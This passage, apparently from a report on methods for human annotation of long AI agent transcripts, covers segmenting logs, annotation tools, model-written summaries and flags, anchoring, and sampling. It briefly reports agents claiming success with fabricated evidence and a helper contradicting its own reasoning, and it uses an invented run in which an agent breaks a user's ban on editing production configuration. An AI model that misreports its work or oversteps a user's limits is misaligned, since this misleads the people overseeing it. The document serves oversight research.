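Repeated transcripts show how often annotators change their minds and in which direction. Suppose 12 of 50 repeats get a different verdict. If six changed from "violated" to "not violated" and six the other way, the annotators are inconsistent but have not drifted. If ten changed to "not violated" and two the other way, they have probably become more lenient. Fifty repeats give self-agreement only to within about 12 percentage points, which is too rough to compare individual annotators. An agent run is easier to remember than a tweet, so several weeks should pass before annotators see it again. The set should include some transcripts with carefully checked reference labels, so that learning can be distinguished from drift.

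Most annotation software records time stamps, but speed is a weak sign of quality. The Setswana students sped up mostly before their agreement fell, and they spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on the others. Time stamps are more useful for catching implausibly fast work, such as a verdict on 30,000 words after five minutes. Recording when each part of the transcript was on screen would also show whether an annotator rushed through the end. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest an alert when the average run of identical labels exceeds 1.8, but that would be useless where violations are rare, because an attentive annotator who flags 5% of items already has an average run of about 10.

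Session limits are mainly a precaution, and the studies here don't support any particular number of hours. Stopping after three transcripts instead of six would add about 167 sessions, or about 14 hours if annotators take five minutes to settle into each one. Breaks should fall between transcripts, since a reader who stops at step 100 may have forgotten step 3 by the time they return. The team can find out whether the limit helps by assigning short and long sessions at random.

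Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all annotators finish a batch within a set window, perhaps 48 hours. That would probably raise agreement, but it could also hide drift. If two annotators both grow more lenient between March and May, they will still agree with each other, and the change will be visible only if they relabel a transcript they first labelled in March.

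## Dividing a transcript into units that can be labelled

Before annotators label an agent run, software usually splits the raw log into units, such as messages or tool calls, and shows each one with the questions to answer about it. Whoever sets up the software decides what annotators can label and which parts of the run they see together, and both choices affect the labels.

### From a log file to a list of questions

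Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, present a tool for labelling agent runs step by step. They built it because researchers who study agent failures usually write their own labelling software and then throw it away. Annotrace prepares a log in five stages:

1. **Parse the format.** Annotrace reads six log formats, including those of the monitoring services LangSmith and Langfuse. It recognizes each format by a marker in the file, so users don't need to know which one they have.

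2. **Order and nest the events.** Each event becomes a step with an actor, a kind (such as a model call or a tool call) and a depth. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's steps appear inside the step that called it. Four of the six formats have this nesting, and the other two give a flat list.

3. **Choose the unit.** The format largely determines how finely Annotrace can divide a run. Some logs store an agent's thoughts, searches, results and answers in a single block of tagged text. Annotrace splits such a block into cycles of thinking, action and response, and leaves the enclosing step unselected so that nobody labels the same material twice.

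4. **Attach questions to kinds of unit.** A question can apply only to tool calls, for instance, or only after a certain answer to an earlier question. An annotator might have to explain what went wrong only after rating an error "Critical". Users write their own questions, so a team could enter one for each clause.

5. **Keep the task in view.** A sidebar shows the question that the agent had to answer and its final answer while the annotator scrolls through the steps.

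One run in the paper shows why the choice of unit matters. A coordinating agent and two helpers correctly answered a trivia question with "Bill McCutcheon", so a single verdict on the whole episode would count the run as a success. But one helper had wasted eight search cycles. Later, the coordinator asked whether McCutcheon was an actor, and a helper replied "yes" although its reasoning had concluded "software engineer". An annotator who judged only the reply would see nothing wrong.

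On 40 runs from an earlier project, Annotrace reproduced all 235 units that the project's researchers had prepared by hand, so a team could keep using the old labels. Tags in the text already marked the cycles, so this result is not evidence that people would divide a run the same way.

Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 between two models, which gave the same answer to 20 of 22 questions. One more disagreement would have lowered the kappa to about 0.73. They report no controlled study with human annotators, so it is unclear whether the tool makes people faster or more accurate.

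Potato, a general annotation tool, offers a similar view called *Trajectory Evaluation*. Each step appears on a card, and the annotator marks it as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For an error, the annotator also chooses a type and a severity and writes a reason. Annotators can pass a correct step without opening the error form, which saves time when, for example, nearly all of a transcript's 200 steps are correct. The sample error types include "scope violation", and a team could replace them with clauses from the behaviour specification.

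Potato also calculates a score for the run. In the sample settings, the score starts at 100 and loses 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 10 for a critical one. This would be a poor summary for specification work, since one critical breach lowers the score as much as ten minor slips. The score also depends on how the software divides the log, because an annotator may mark a forbidden edit once if the software records it as one step and twice if it records it as two.

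Potato can convert 15 log formats, attach questions to the whole run or to a highlighted phrase, and collapse tool results to make a long run easier to scroll through. Collapsing tool results is risky when annotators are labelling against clauses about honesty, because the evidence that an agent misreported a test is usually in the test's output.

### Messages, calls, cycles and subtasks

No single unit suits every clause.

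| Unit | A question it suits | What an annotator may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Did the agent insult the user? | A second action in the same message |
| Tool call | Was this kind of command allowed? | The agent's reason and the result |
| Cycle of reasoning, action and result | Did the agent's reply match what it found? | Instructions from earlier cycles |
| Subtask | Was the change in proportion to the job? | The exact step at fault |
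| Whole episode | Did the agent keep to a ban throughout? | Details, if the annotator skims |

Messages and tool calls do not correspond one-to-one with actions. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) gives the example of a shop's agent that tells a customer a blue version is available and asks whether to change the order. That message both presents an option and asks for permission. Several database look-ups, on the other hand, may amount to one act of gathering records. Li and colleagues therefore label actions instead of messages. For each action, they list the steps that carry it out separately from the customer messages and tool results that explain it. In the coding run, the edit at step 140 would be the action and the ban at step 3 would be part of its context.

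As a test of the scheme, the same model labelled 32 runs twice in separate sessions. The two sets of about 500 actions overlapped at 0.982 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a match also required the same context, overlap fell to 0.798. So the model was much more consistent about what the agent did than about which earlier events mattered, and many clauses depend on those earlier events. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, and no person labelled the runs for comparison. The model saw only the first 110 characters of each tool input and result.

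### How fine the categories should be

Finer categories give more detail but can greatly reduce agreement between annotators. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts what agents do into 10 actions, such as planning and retrieval, then into 46 sub-actions and 120 finer categories. The table shows how well human annotators agreed on 90 quotations from agent runs.

| Level | Categories | Same label | Kappa | 95% interval |
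|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 10 | 85.9% | 0.81 | 0.70–0.91 |
| Sub-action | 46 | 48.4% | 0.44 | 0.32–0.56 |
| Finest | 120 | 29.7% | 0.27 | 0.16–0.38 |

Some of this drop is unavoidable, because annotators who disagree about the action cannot agree on the sub-action. But even when they chose the same action, they chose the same sub-action only about 56% of the time.

People agreed better on clearer material. Two of the researchers reached kappas of 0.87 for actions and 0.72 for sub-actions on 20 sentences from research papers that described agents' behaviour. They had already spent about an hour and a half discussing disagreements over other sentences.

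At the finest level of labelling, models agreed with each other much better than they agreed with a person. Gao and colleagues had three models label agent runs and compared their labels on 523 passages that all three had picked out. Fleiss' kappa was 0.76 for actions and 0.65 for the finest categories. When the researchers compared each model with a person on 36 quotations, kappa for the finest categories was only 0.27 to 0.33. As with flattery in the study of chatbot replies, agreement between models was a poor guide to agreement with people.

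Agreement also depends on how similar the categories are. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe agent runs. On average, they matched the final reference labels 84.7% of the time for the source of the risk and for the kind of harm, but only 67.3% for how the agent failed. *ATBench* attributes the lower figure to the failure categories being closer in meaning.

For a specification project, it makes sense to ask a coarse question first, such as whether the agent stayed within the agreed scope, and to ask about the kind of breach only if it did not. The violation rate then doesn't depend on the fine categories. But only the steps that both annotators flag will have two answers to the second question. In the earlier example of 200 steps, A and B flagged only four steps in common, which is too few to measure agreement on the kind of breach.

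### Where a unit begins

The log shows where a message or a tool call begins, but someone has to decide where a subtask begins. *Trajectories That Segment Themselves* (2026) compares one person's subtask boundaries with 40 that agents had declared in 13 runs. The person placed 62 boundaries, which came within one step of 24 of the declared boundaries, while random placement would have matched about 11.5. This reader was the first author, who did not know the code well, and an expert would probably do better.

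In *TutorTrace* (2026), annotators watched recordings of students learning to program. They generally agreed on what a student was doing but not on exactly when it started and ended, and they found placing the boundaries the hardest part. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026) reports the opposite for one person who repeatedly divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled the function of each. Kappa was 0.30 to 0.45 higher for the boundaries than for the labels. The results probably differ because the students' activities were easier to name than the functions of the myth segments. The timing differences in *TutorTrace* were also small, at 2.3 seconds on average.

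None of these studies tested whether two experts would divide an agent run in the same places. If annotators choose their own boundaries, two people who both object to the edit at step 140 may seem to disagree because one starts the subtask at step 132 and the other at step 138. A team can avoid this by giving every annotator the same boundaries.

### Counts from different systems

Even when software sets the boundaries, counts of lines or steps may not be comparable between systems. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) compares logs from two agent frameworks, OpenHands and SWE-agent, on the same collection of software repairs. With Claude 4 as the model, the logs averaged 2,004 lines in OpenHands and 144,587 in SWE-agent. Yet after the paper's tool merged repeated actions, the OpenHands runs had more distinct actions, averaging 60 compared with 46 for SWE-agent.

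A violation rate per line would therefore make SWE-agent look far safer even if the two systems broke rules equally often. Rates per step have the same problem, because systems also divide their work into steps differently. Rates per episode are more comparable, as are rates per opportunity, such as the share of edits to settings files that broke a ban.

Merging repeated actions creates another problem, because the same edit may be allowed at step 50 and forbidden at step 140. Jyu and colleagues' viewer keeps a tab for each occurrence, but the annotator has to open the right one.

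### Separating the ban from the breach

Suppose that a team divides the 200-step coding run at its subtask boundaries and gives each segment to a different annotator.

| Segment | Steps | What happens | Label from the segment alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 1–24 | The user bans changes to the production configuration at step 3, and the agent reads the code | Not violated |
| Diagnosis | 25–88 | The agent runs the tests and traces the failures | Not violated |
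| Code repair | 89–131 | The agent edits the code | Not violated |
| Settings | 132–158 | The agent raises a timeout at step 140 | Not violated |
| Final tests | 159–200 | The tests pass, and the agent reports that it has finished | Not violated |

Together, these labels produce the wrong verdict for the episode. A second group of annotators would probably give the same five labels, so the team would see perfect agreement on a wrong answer. Labelling only a sample of steps can cause the same problem, because the sample may include the ban or the breach but not both.

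Letting the segments overlap is the simplest fix, but it does not help here. If each segment also included the last ten steps of the one before, annotators would read 40 extra steps, or 20% more, and the fourth annotator would still start at step 122, far from the ban at step 3. Overlap is more useful when the relevant steps are close together, as when a test fails just before a cut and the agent misreports the result just after it.

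Pinning the ban above every segment would show it to the fourth annotator, but that annotator would also need to know that the edited file belongs to the production configuration. Annotrace's sidebar and Potato's task description might not be enough, because the user added the ban after making the original request.

An incomplete list of pinned instructions can also lead annotators to mark false violations, for instance if it leaves out a later message that lifted an earlier ban. Many agent runs contain only a few user messages, so the team can pin them all in full, with their step numbers. In a chat of several hundred turns, about half of the messages come from the user, and someone has to select the instructions that still matter. The agent's own promises would need a separate list.

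Links can take an annotator from one part of the run to another. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, a viewer that shows each subtask as a card. Selecting a card or an action opens the matching part of the conversation. To label step 140, however, the annotator needs a link to an instruction 137 steps earlier. A search for the file's name would not find that instruction if the user had written only "production configuration".

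Annotators can record such links themselves, as they did in *CUA-Recovery* by citing steps with each label, but those links cannot help the first annotator find the ban.

One person still has to consider the whole run to apply clauses about disclosure or repeated conduct. That person could apply them last, using the segment labels and the pinned instructions.

### Whether a divided view helps readers

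These problems are much smaller when one person reads the whole run and the software divides only the display. Several small studies have compared divided views with plainer ones. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested a viewer that separates reasoning, tool calls and results. *DiLLS* (2026) describes a view with layers for plans, actions and individual operations. *AgentStepper* (2026) tested a tool that shows a coding agent's run as a series of events, each with a one-sentence summary. Jyu and colleagues also tested their viewer.

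| Study | People | Task | Plainer view | Divided view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Look up facts about a run | 145 seconds per question, 80% correct | 90 seconds per question, 93% correct |
| *DiLLS* | 12 | Find failures within 20 minutes | 2.25 failures per person | 3.67 failures per person |
| Jyu and colleagues | 5 | Find runs with given features within 10 minutes | 8% correct | 84% correct |
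| *AgentStepper* | 5 with the divided view, plus a control group | Find a bug in an agent's program | 1 person succeeded | 3 people succeeded |

The largest difference is the least convincing, because Jyu and colleagues had everyone use the plain view first and used tasks that favour a visual display, such as finding a command repeated at least 20 times. Zhao and colleagues varied the order, but their comparison was with another trace viewer, not a raw log.

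*DiLLS* is the most useful of these studies for annotation because it also shows whether people found the same failures. Three people examined each run in each view. With the divided view, all three identified 58% of the failures that anyone found, compared with 20% for the plain log. The divided view was especially helpful for failures that involved comparing a plan with later actions, for which users of the plain log had to scroll back and forth. So a divided display can help with failures that span several units if the reader still has the whole run. But the divided view in this study also included model-written summaries and marks on failed actions, which may have led all three people to the same places.

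In *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers reviewed long research runs and found it easier to see which options the agent had rejected when the software showed them as a tree than in the plain log, where the same information was hard to find. The participants rated their own understanding, so the study does not show whether they understood the runs more accurately. *TraceView* (2026) likewise collected the opinions of five computer scientists.

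No participant in these studies had to check a run against a specification. A direct test would give one group the plain log of the coding run and another group the same steps in segments, with pinned instructions but no model-written text. Researchers could then count how many people in each group connected the edit at step 140 with the ban at step 3.

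## Summaries, flags and draft labels supplied by a model

A language model can process a long transcript before the annotator reads it and supply anything from a table of contents to a finished label. More complete help can save more work, but it leaves less of the final judgement to a person.

| Form of help | What the annotator sees | How it could save time | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
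| Factual summary | A short description of each stretch of the run | The annotator skips stretches that look irrelevant | Skipping a stretch whose summary left out the important step |
| Search | Steps that match a query | The annotator finds an instruction without scrolling | Treating an empty result as proof that nothing is there |
| Flags | Steps that an automated judge considers faulty, usually with a reason | The annotator reads closely only around the flags | Clearing every step without a flag |
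| Draft label | A proposed verdict, with evidence | The annotator checks an answer instead of working one out | Accepting a plausible but wrong verdict |

Even a factual summary requires choosing what to mention. In the invented coding run, the ban is at step 3 and the forbidden edit is at step 140. A model might summarise the opening as "the user reports a failing service and the agent reads the code" and the later stretch as "the agent raises a timeout and reruns the tests". Both descriptions are accurate and free of judgement, but an annotator who relied on them would have no reason to open step 3 or examine step 140 closely.

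Search lets the annotator decide what to look for. Searching for "production" would find the ban, but only an annotator who already suspected a ban would try it. A model could handle a broader request, such as "show every message that restricts what the agent may edit", and return steps that the annotator can read in the original. An empty result would be less trustworthy, because the model may have missed an unusually worded restriction.

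### Summaries for navigation

The students who traced failed runs for *LongRCA Bench* had summaries written by DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview. Zhang and colleagues asked the model to describe the recorded activity without judging the cause of the failure, and kept its summaries separate from the fields where annotators entered their labels. Each label needed a written reason supported by the task and the original record, and the researchers excluded submissions with too little evidence.

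These rules protect against a summary that invents an event, because an annotator can't cite something that isn't in the record. They protect much less against omissions, because an annotator could write a well-supported reason for choosing step 90 without learning that the summary had left out a better candidate at step 40. Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with annotators who worked without summaries, so it is unclear how often this happened. Pairs of annotators often disagreed about the exact step, so the summaries didn't lead everyone to the same answer.

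The main evaluation used DeepSeek V4 Flash to run all six automated methods, so the annotators and the methods could have overlooked the same steps. That would make the model look more accurate than it is. The results show no obvious sign of this. On a subset of 200 runs, the best method found the exact root step 27% of the time with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. The other two may be stronger models, though, which could hide a small advantage for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

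Summaries can repeat an agent's false account of its own work. In *Failure as a Process*, a study of coding agents, 26% of failed runs included a claim of success backed by fabricated evidence. A model summarizing such a run from the agent's messages might report that the tests passed. For clauses about honesty, a summary should therefore give the agent's claim and the tool's output separately, with the step number of each.

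### Flags from an automated judge

For *Counsel*, Pisupati and colleagues had three versions of an automated judge examine each step an agent took in customer-service and data-science tasks, and flag steps. The judge saw only what the agent had seen up to that step. Human annotators, who could see the whole run, then gave each flagged step one of three labels: the flag was right, it was in the right place but gave a poor reason, or the judge should not have flagged the step.

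On the 15 runs that all three annotators labelled, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78. That is good agreement, but the judge had already chosen the steps, which made the task easier than finding errors. The score doesn't show whether the annotators would have found the same errors on their own.

The annotators did not simply accept what the judges told them. They rejected 287 of the 1,131 flags, or 25%, and found fault with the reasoning in another 289. The rejection rate varied widely between judges:

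| Judge | Flags | Rejected by annotators | Flags in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 16% | 362 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 41% | 266 |
| Qwen3 | 248 | 13% | 216 |

Annotators rejected a smaller share of flags from Qwen3 than from any other judge. But they accepted only 216 locations from Qwen3, compared with 362 from GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, so Qwen3 must have missed at least 146 errors that GPT-OSS-120B found. A team that used only Qwen3 would see few bad flags and have no sign of the missed errors.

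Errors that all three judges missed are absent from the data because annotators labelled only the flagged steps. Pisupati and colleagues say their design puts the precision of the flags ahead of completeness. If each agent attempted every task once, there were 280 runs, of which 225 had a flag, and nobody reviewed the other 55.

The main difficulty with any aid that selects what to show is that its omissions are harder to catch than its false flags. An annotator can read a wrongly flagged step and reject the flag, but when the judge misses a violation, nothing prompts the annotator to check that step. False flags can still do harm, because checking them takes time and a persuasive reason may convince the annotator.

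Badave and colleagues used a design that exposes both kinds of mistake. They had a model label the industrial-maintenance runs for hallucinations, and then had people review the same runs without seeing the model's labels. The kappa between the model and the reviewers was 0.456. Together with the published totals, that implies these counts:

| | Reviewer found a hallucination | Reviewer found none |
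|---|---|---|
| **Model found a hallucination** | 141 | 36 |
| **Model found none** | 12 | 35 |

If people had reviewed only the runs that the model flagged, they could still have cleared the 36 in the top right. But they would have missed the 12 in the bottom left, which are 8% of the runs in which a reviewer found a hallucination, and those runs would have entered the dataset as clean. The reviewers could be wrong too, so both cells count disagreements rather than proven errors by the model.

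A judge can miss far more than 8%. *Failure as a Process* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a monitor that read only the beginning of a run and predicted whether the agent had already passed the point after which it never recovered. The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 28.8% of the failures. When the agent failed because it ignored a requirement, the monitor caught only 3% of failures if given just the task's name, and 22% if also given the core requirements. A judge that reads the complete record has an easier task, but this increase still suggests that a team should give its judge the clauses and the user's standing instructions instead of asking it to look for errors in general.

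Whether flags help depends on how carefully annotators read the unflagged steps. Suppose an annotator working alone notices 70% of violations and a judge independently flags 70%. If the annotator accepts every correct flag and reads the unflagged steps as carefully as before, the two together catch 91%. If the annotator reads only the flagged steps, the two together catch 70%, the same as the annotator alone, but in less time.

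A weaker judge can make the labels worse. If it flags only 40% of violations, the annotator must catch half of the rest to match the 70% they would have caught alone. The 91% is optimistic, because people and models probably find some of the same violations hard to spot.

To keep the full benefit, the annotator can finish a verdict before the software reveals the flags. The annotator can then revise the verdict, and the team keeps both versions. Comparing them would show how many violations the judge added and how many it missed, but the annotator would save no reading time.

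### Draft labels and shared mistakes

For *Failure as a Process*, Claude Opus 4.6 drafted a full annotation of each run, with supporting evidence. Two of the project's four annotators then independently reviewed the complete record of every failed run, verified the evidence and decided each label. They marked three steps (the decisive error, the step after which the agent never recovered, and the step where the failure first became visible) and chose a root cause from nine types.

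The two annotators agreed closely. Kappa was 0.83 for the root cause, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was at least 0.94 for the three steps. Across all the main labels, the values ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.

That contrasts sharply with the 40.3% agreement on the exact root step in *LongRCA Bench*, but the two figures are hard to compare. A weighted kappa counts steps 7 and 8 as nearly the same answer, while exact agreement counts them as different. The failed runs in *Failure as a Process* were also much shorter, with a median of 27 steps, and the decisive error typically came at step 7. The shared draft may also have raised agreement, but the published figures don't show by how much.

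A shared draft can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Suppose two annotators working alone each find the correct root step in 63% of runs and never choose the same wrong step. They will agree in 40% of runs. Now suppose both see a draft that is also correct in 63% of runs, and each adopts it without really checking it 80% of the time. Agreement rises to 78%, but each annotator is still right in only 63% of runs.

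In about 24% of runs, both annotators would now adopt the same wrong answer from the draft. Adjudication would not correct these labels, because the annotators would agree. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) make the same general point about agreement in *Bias in the Loop*. They also cite earlier work which found that errors tend to be systematic when people correct machine-drafted labels and more random when they label alone.

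*Failure as a Process* took several precautions that probably limited this problem. The draft came with evidence, so annotators had something specific to verify. They reviewed the whole record instead of only the cited steps, worked from a fixed codebook and made the final decision on every label. The researchers added the human review because even strong models often misjudge code-related outputs.

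The paper doesn't report how often the annotators changed a draft label, or how well people agreed when they labelled without drafts. Changes to 30% of the labels would be good evidence of real checking, while changes to only 1% would mean either that the drafts were excellent or that the checking was superficial. Having two people label 50 of the failed runs without drafts would have helped to settle this. At 40 minutes a reading, they would have needed about 67 hours between them.

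Draft labels cause another problem if a team later uses the final labels to score automated judges. A judge built on the model that wrote the drafts will match any errors the annotators did not correct, so it will score better than an equally good judge built on a different model. The team should at least score that judge against labels from people who never saw the drafts.

### Experiments with people who check suggestions

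Anchoring is the tendency of annotators to stay close to a label they have already seen. *Bias in the Loop* is a large randomized experiment on how people respond to suggested answers, although it does not measure anchoring directly. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure attributed to an AI, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared these figures themselves to control the errors.

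They varied three things at random:

- For half of the workers, the first three suggestions were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong.
- Some workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to say that it was wrong.
- Some were offered a bonus of £0.75 if they finished in the most accurate 10%.

The results come from the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong suggestion. The bonus made no meaningful difference. Neither did the first three suggestions, which is some evidence against the idea that people quickly form a lasting opinion of a system and stop checking it.

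Requiring people to enter a correction made them reject fewer suggestions overall, so they let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer correct ones. Beck and colleagues emphasize the wrong figures that people let through, but overall accuracy barely changed. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in a statistical model that accounted for other factors.

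Neither accuracy figure is impressive, because someone who rejected all seven suggestions without reading them would have scored 57%. The workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% when spotting the error required applying the definitions in the instructions.

Checking a draft label against a specification involves both kinds of work. An annotator can easily see that the draft cites a step that doesn't contain the quoted edit, but will find it harder to see that the draft has applied the clause on side effects too narrowly. Trained annotators should do better than online workers with a short tutorial, but the gap between 82% and 31% suggests that the errors they leave uncorrected are more likely to be in how a draft applies a clause than in what it cites.

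Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, although they also rejected more correct ones. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably view AI more favourably than most people and may therefore miss errors when they check automated systems, which could also apply to a developer's own staff.

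Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions. It therefore cannot show how much the suggestions shifted people's answers, or whether people would have been more accurate without them. They cite an earlier study that found stronger anchoring when people had less time to decide, which is worrying for annotators who have half an hour for a transcript that takes two hours to read.

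In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of people checking facts in AI outputs, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made the checkers more accurate. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its own label, confidence and explanation, but their trust better matched its reliability when it showed only search results and evidence.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. For a transcript, a model could instead show only the evidence, such as step 3 beside step 140, without saying whether the agent broke a rule. The annotator would still have to make the judgement, but the model would have chosen the steps. If it left out a permission given at step 90, the annotator could not tell from the two steps shown.

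The evidence that suggestions save time is mixed and comes from short texts. In *AnnoABSA* (2026), eight people labelled opinions in short texts with and without suggestions from a model. Suggestions cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds, or about 30%. *AnnoABSA* also cites larger savings from other studies, such as 73% for spotting propaganda in tweets. These time savings don't show whether the labels were as good, since people also work faster when they accept suggestions without checking them.

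*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that suggestions from either GPT-4 or Llama did not make annotators faster at subjective labelling tasks, though the researchers had predicted they would. Annotators who received suggestions also had to rate the quality of each one, which may have used up any time they saved. But the result is plausible even without the rating, because a careful annotator has to read both the text and the suggestion.

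Asking annotators how easy the work feels is a poor substitute for measuring their accuracy. In *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (2025), annotators labelled the moral arguments in social media posts about vaccination. They reported that labels and explanations from a model greatly reduced their mental effort and left them over 60% less exhausted. Such help might reduce fatigue on long transcripts, but the drop in effort might also mean that the annotators were checking less.

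### A test of what the help leaves out

A team can measure the benefits and omissions of model-supplied summaries, flags and draft labels together if it knows where the violations are. It would start with transcripts that experts have carefully checked and found clean, plant a violation in a copy of each, and prepare different versions of the model's help. The planted violations should be as hard to notice as real ones.

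| Transcript | What the help shows | What a comparison with unaided readers measures |
|---|---|---|
| Contains a violation | The summary mentions the violation | Whether help reduces misses |
| Contains the same violation | The summary describes the surrounding steps but leaves the violation out | Whether help increases misses |
| Clean | The judge flags a harmless step | Whether help causes false alarms |

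A randomly chosen group would read the same transcripts without any help. As before, each annotator would see only one version of a transcript and would cite evidence. A verdict of "violated" would count as a find only if the annotator cited the planted violation. The software would time each reading from when the annotator opens the transcript until they submit a verdict, including time spent checking the help.

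Preferably, different people should read with and without the model's help. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people who had worked with AI became more bored and less motivated when they went back to working alone. If a team has too few experts for separate groups, half should begin without help and half with it.

The results might look like this. Unaided readers miss 30% of the planted violations. Readers with a summary miss 10% when it mentions the violation and 55% when it doesn't. Whether the summaries help overall then depends on how often they leave violations out:

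| Share of violations that the summaries omit | Violations missed by readers with summaries |
|---|---|
| 20% | 19% |
| 44% | 30%, the same as without help |
| 60% | 37% |

The team can estimate the omission rate separately, with little work, by having the model summarize many transcripts with known violations and counting how many violations the summaries leave out. Real violations from earlier projects are better for this than planted ones, which may be easier for a model to notice. The labels from those projects should come from people who read the transcripts without the model's help, because otherwise the known violations will not include the ones the model tends to omit.

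The test needs five sets of readings: two on clean transcripts, with and without help, and three on transcripts that contain a violation, without help and with each of the two summaries. As in the fatigue check, 93 readings per set would be enough to detect a rise in misses from 30% to 50%. That number would also be enough to detect a rise in false alarms from 10% to about 26%. The five sets would take about 271 hours, plus the time to prepare the transcripts. The team would need more readings if a few annotators supplied most of them, because one person's results tend to be similar.

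That is a lot to add to a 650-hour project, so it makes more sense for a developer that will use the same help across several projects. A smaller version without the clean transcripts would take about 163 hours and would measure omissions but not false alarms. Either version could use software that a team already has for analysing transcripts, such as Transluce's Docent or the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect Scout. The team should repeat at least the omission count whenever it changes the model or the prompt, because the new summaries may omit different things.

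## Sampling turns or reading whole episodes

A team can ask annotators to label only part of a long transcript, for example 20 random turns from each episode. Random turns give a fair estimate of the share of turns that violate a clause, but they are a poor way to learn the share of episodes that contain any violation or the worst thing the model did in any episode.

### What 20 turns out of 200 can show

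Suppose a model wrote 200 turns in a conversation and two of them break a clause. The chance that a random sample of 20 turns includes neither is (180 / 200) × (179 / 199), or 81%, so the sample includes at least one violation only 19% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the annotator would have to label 155 of the 200 turns. If one violation is much worse than the other, a sample of 20 has a 10% chance of including the worse one.

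An annotator who judges whole episodes from the sample will therefore mark as clean most of the episodes that contain a violation. If 30% of all episodes are like this one and the rest are clean, an annotator who reads 20 turns from each would find violations in only 5.7% of episodes.

The same samples work much better for estimating the share of turns with a violation. Most contain no violation and give an estimate of 0%, but some contain one or both and give an estimate of 5% or 10%. Over many conversations like this one, the estimates average to the correct 1%.

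However, the share of turns that break a clause does not determine the share of episodes that contain a violation. If each episode has 200 model turns and 0.3% of all turns break a clause, 60% of episodes might contain one violation, or 30% might contain two, or 6% might contain ten. Annotators need to label whole episodes to tell these cases apart.

If a team draws the same number of turns from every episode regardless of length, even its estimate of the share of turns that break a clause will be wrong. Suppose one episode has 100 turns, of which 10 break a clause, and another has 900, of which 9 do. Sampling 20 turns from each would give an average rate of about 5.5%, but the true rate is 19 in 1,000, or 1.9%. Weighting each episode's result by its number of turns corrects this.

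### Turn labels and ratings of whole conversations

The main experiments on this choice date from 2022 and 2023 and involve chatbots and summaries that are now obsolete, but their results on methods are still useful.

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of having crowdworkers judge dialogue models in conversations with six messages from each side. Some workers chose between two models' replies at every turn while chatting. Others read two finished conversations and chose the better speaker. A third group chatted with one model, marked each reply, and rated the whole conversation at the end. The researchers expected one model to be the best, so a method was more sensitive if it made that model win more often. The table gives that model's win rates over three questions, such as which speaker sounded more human.

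| How the two models differed | Choice at each turn | Choice between whole conversations | Marks for each reply | Rating at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of replies | 74–84% | 77–85% | 52–60% | 58–65% |
| Size of the model | 49–55% | 56–61% | 52–59% | 60–66% |
| Training on dialogue | 85–93% | 54–70% | 60–64% | 70–73% |

No method was best throughout. Choosing at each turn worked best when one model's replies often made little sense in context, and judging whole conversations worked slightly better when the difference between the models was subtle. People who compared whole conversations noticed the nonsensical replies less, which Smith and colleagues think may be because they were reading other people's conversations, while those who chose at each turn were taking part in the conversation themselves.

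They also found that a worker's final rating followed the marks for later turns more closely than those for earlier ones. If that happens after six replies, an annotator rating a 200-step agent run as a whole could easily give too little weight to the beginning. A verdict on a specific clause should be less vulnerable to this, as long as the annotator cites the steps it depends on.

The labels in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) are closer to specification work. Annotators marked every message by four chatbots for the presence or absence of behaviours such as self-contradiction or ignoring the user. The 400 conversations averaged about 30 messages, half of them from the chatbot. On 100 conversations that two people labelled, agreement was generally higher for these yes-or-no labels than for 1-to-5 ratings of either a turn or a whole conversation. The agreement figures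 for insults and incomprehensible replies were very uncertain because there were so few examples.

Applying the final set of turn labels took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for rating the whole conversation on eight qualities. Finch and colleagues consider the whole-conversation rating a cost-effective measure of overall quality, and recommend the turn labels for finding particular strengths and weaknesses. Their annotators labelled every turn, so the study doesn't show what labelling only a sample of turns would have missed.

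Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested partial labelling in *LongEval*. Annotators checked whether summaries of stories and biomedical papers were faithful to the source. The researchers split each summary into short units, mostly clauses, and three people judged every unit in 120 summaries. Scores based on these judgements differed less between annotators than single scores for whole summaries, with an average standard deviation of 7.8 rather than 14.0 on a 100-point scale.

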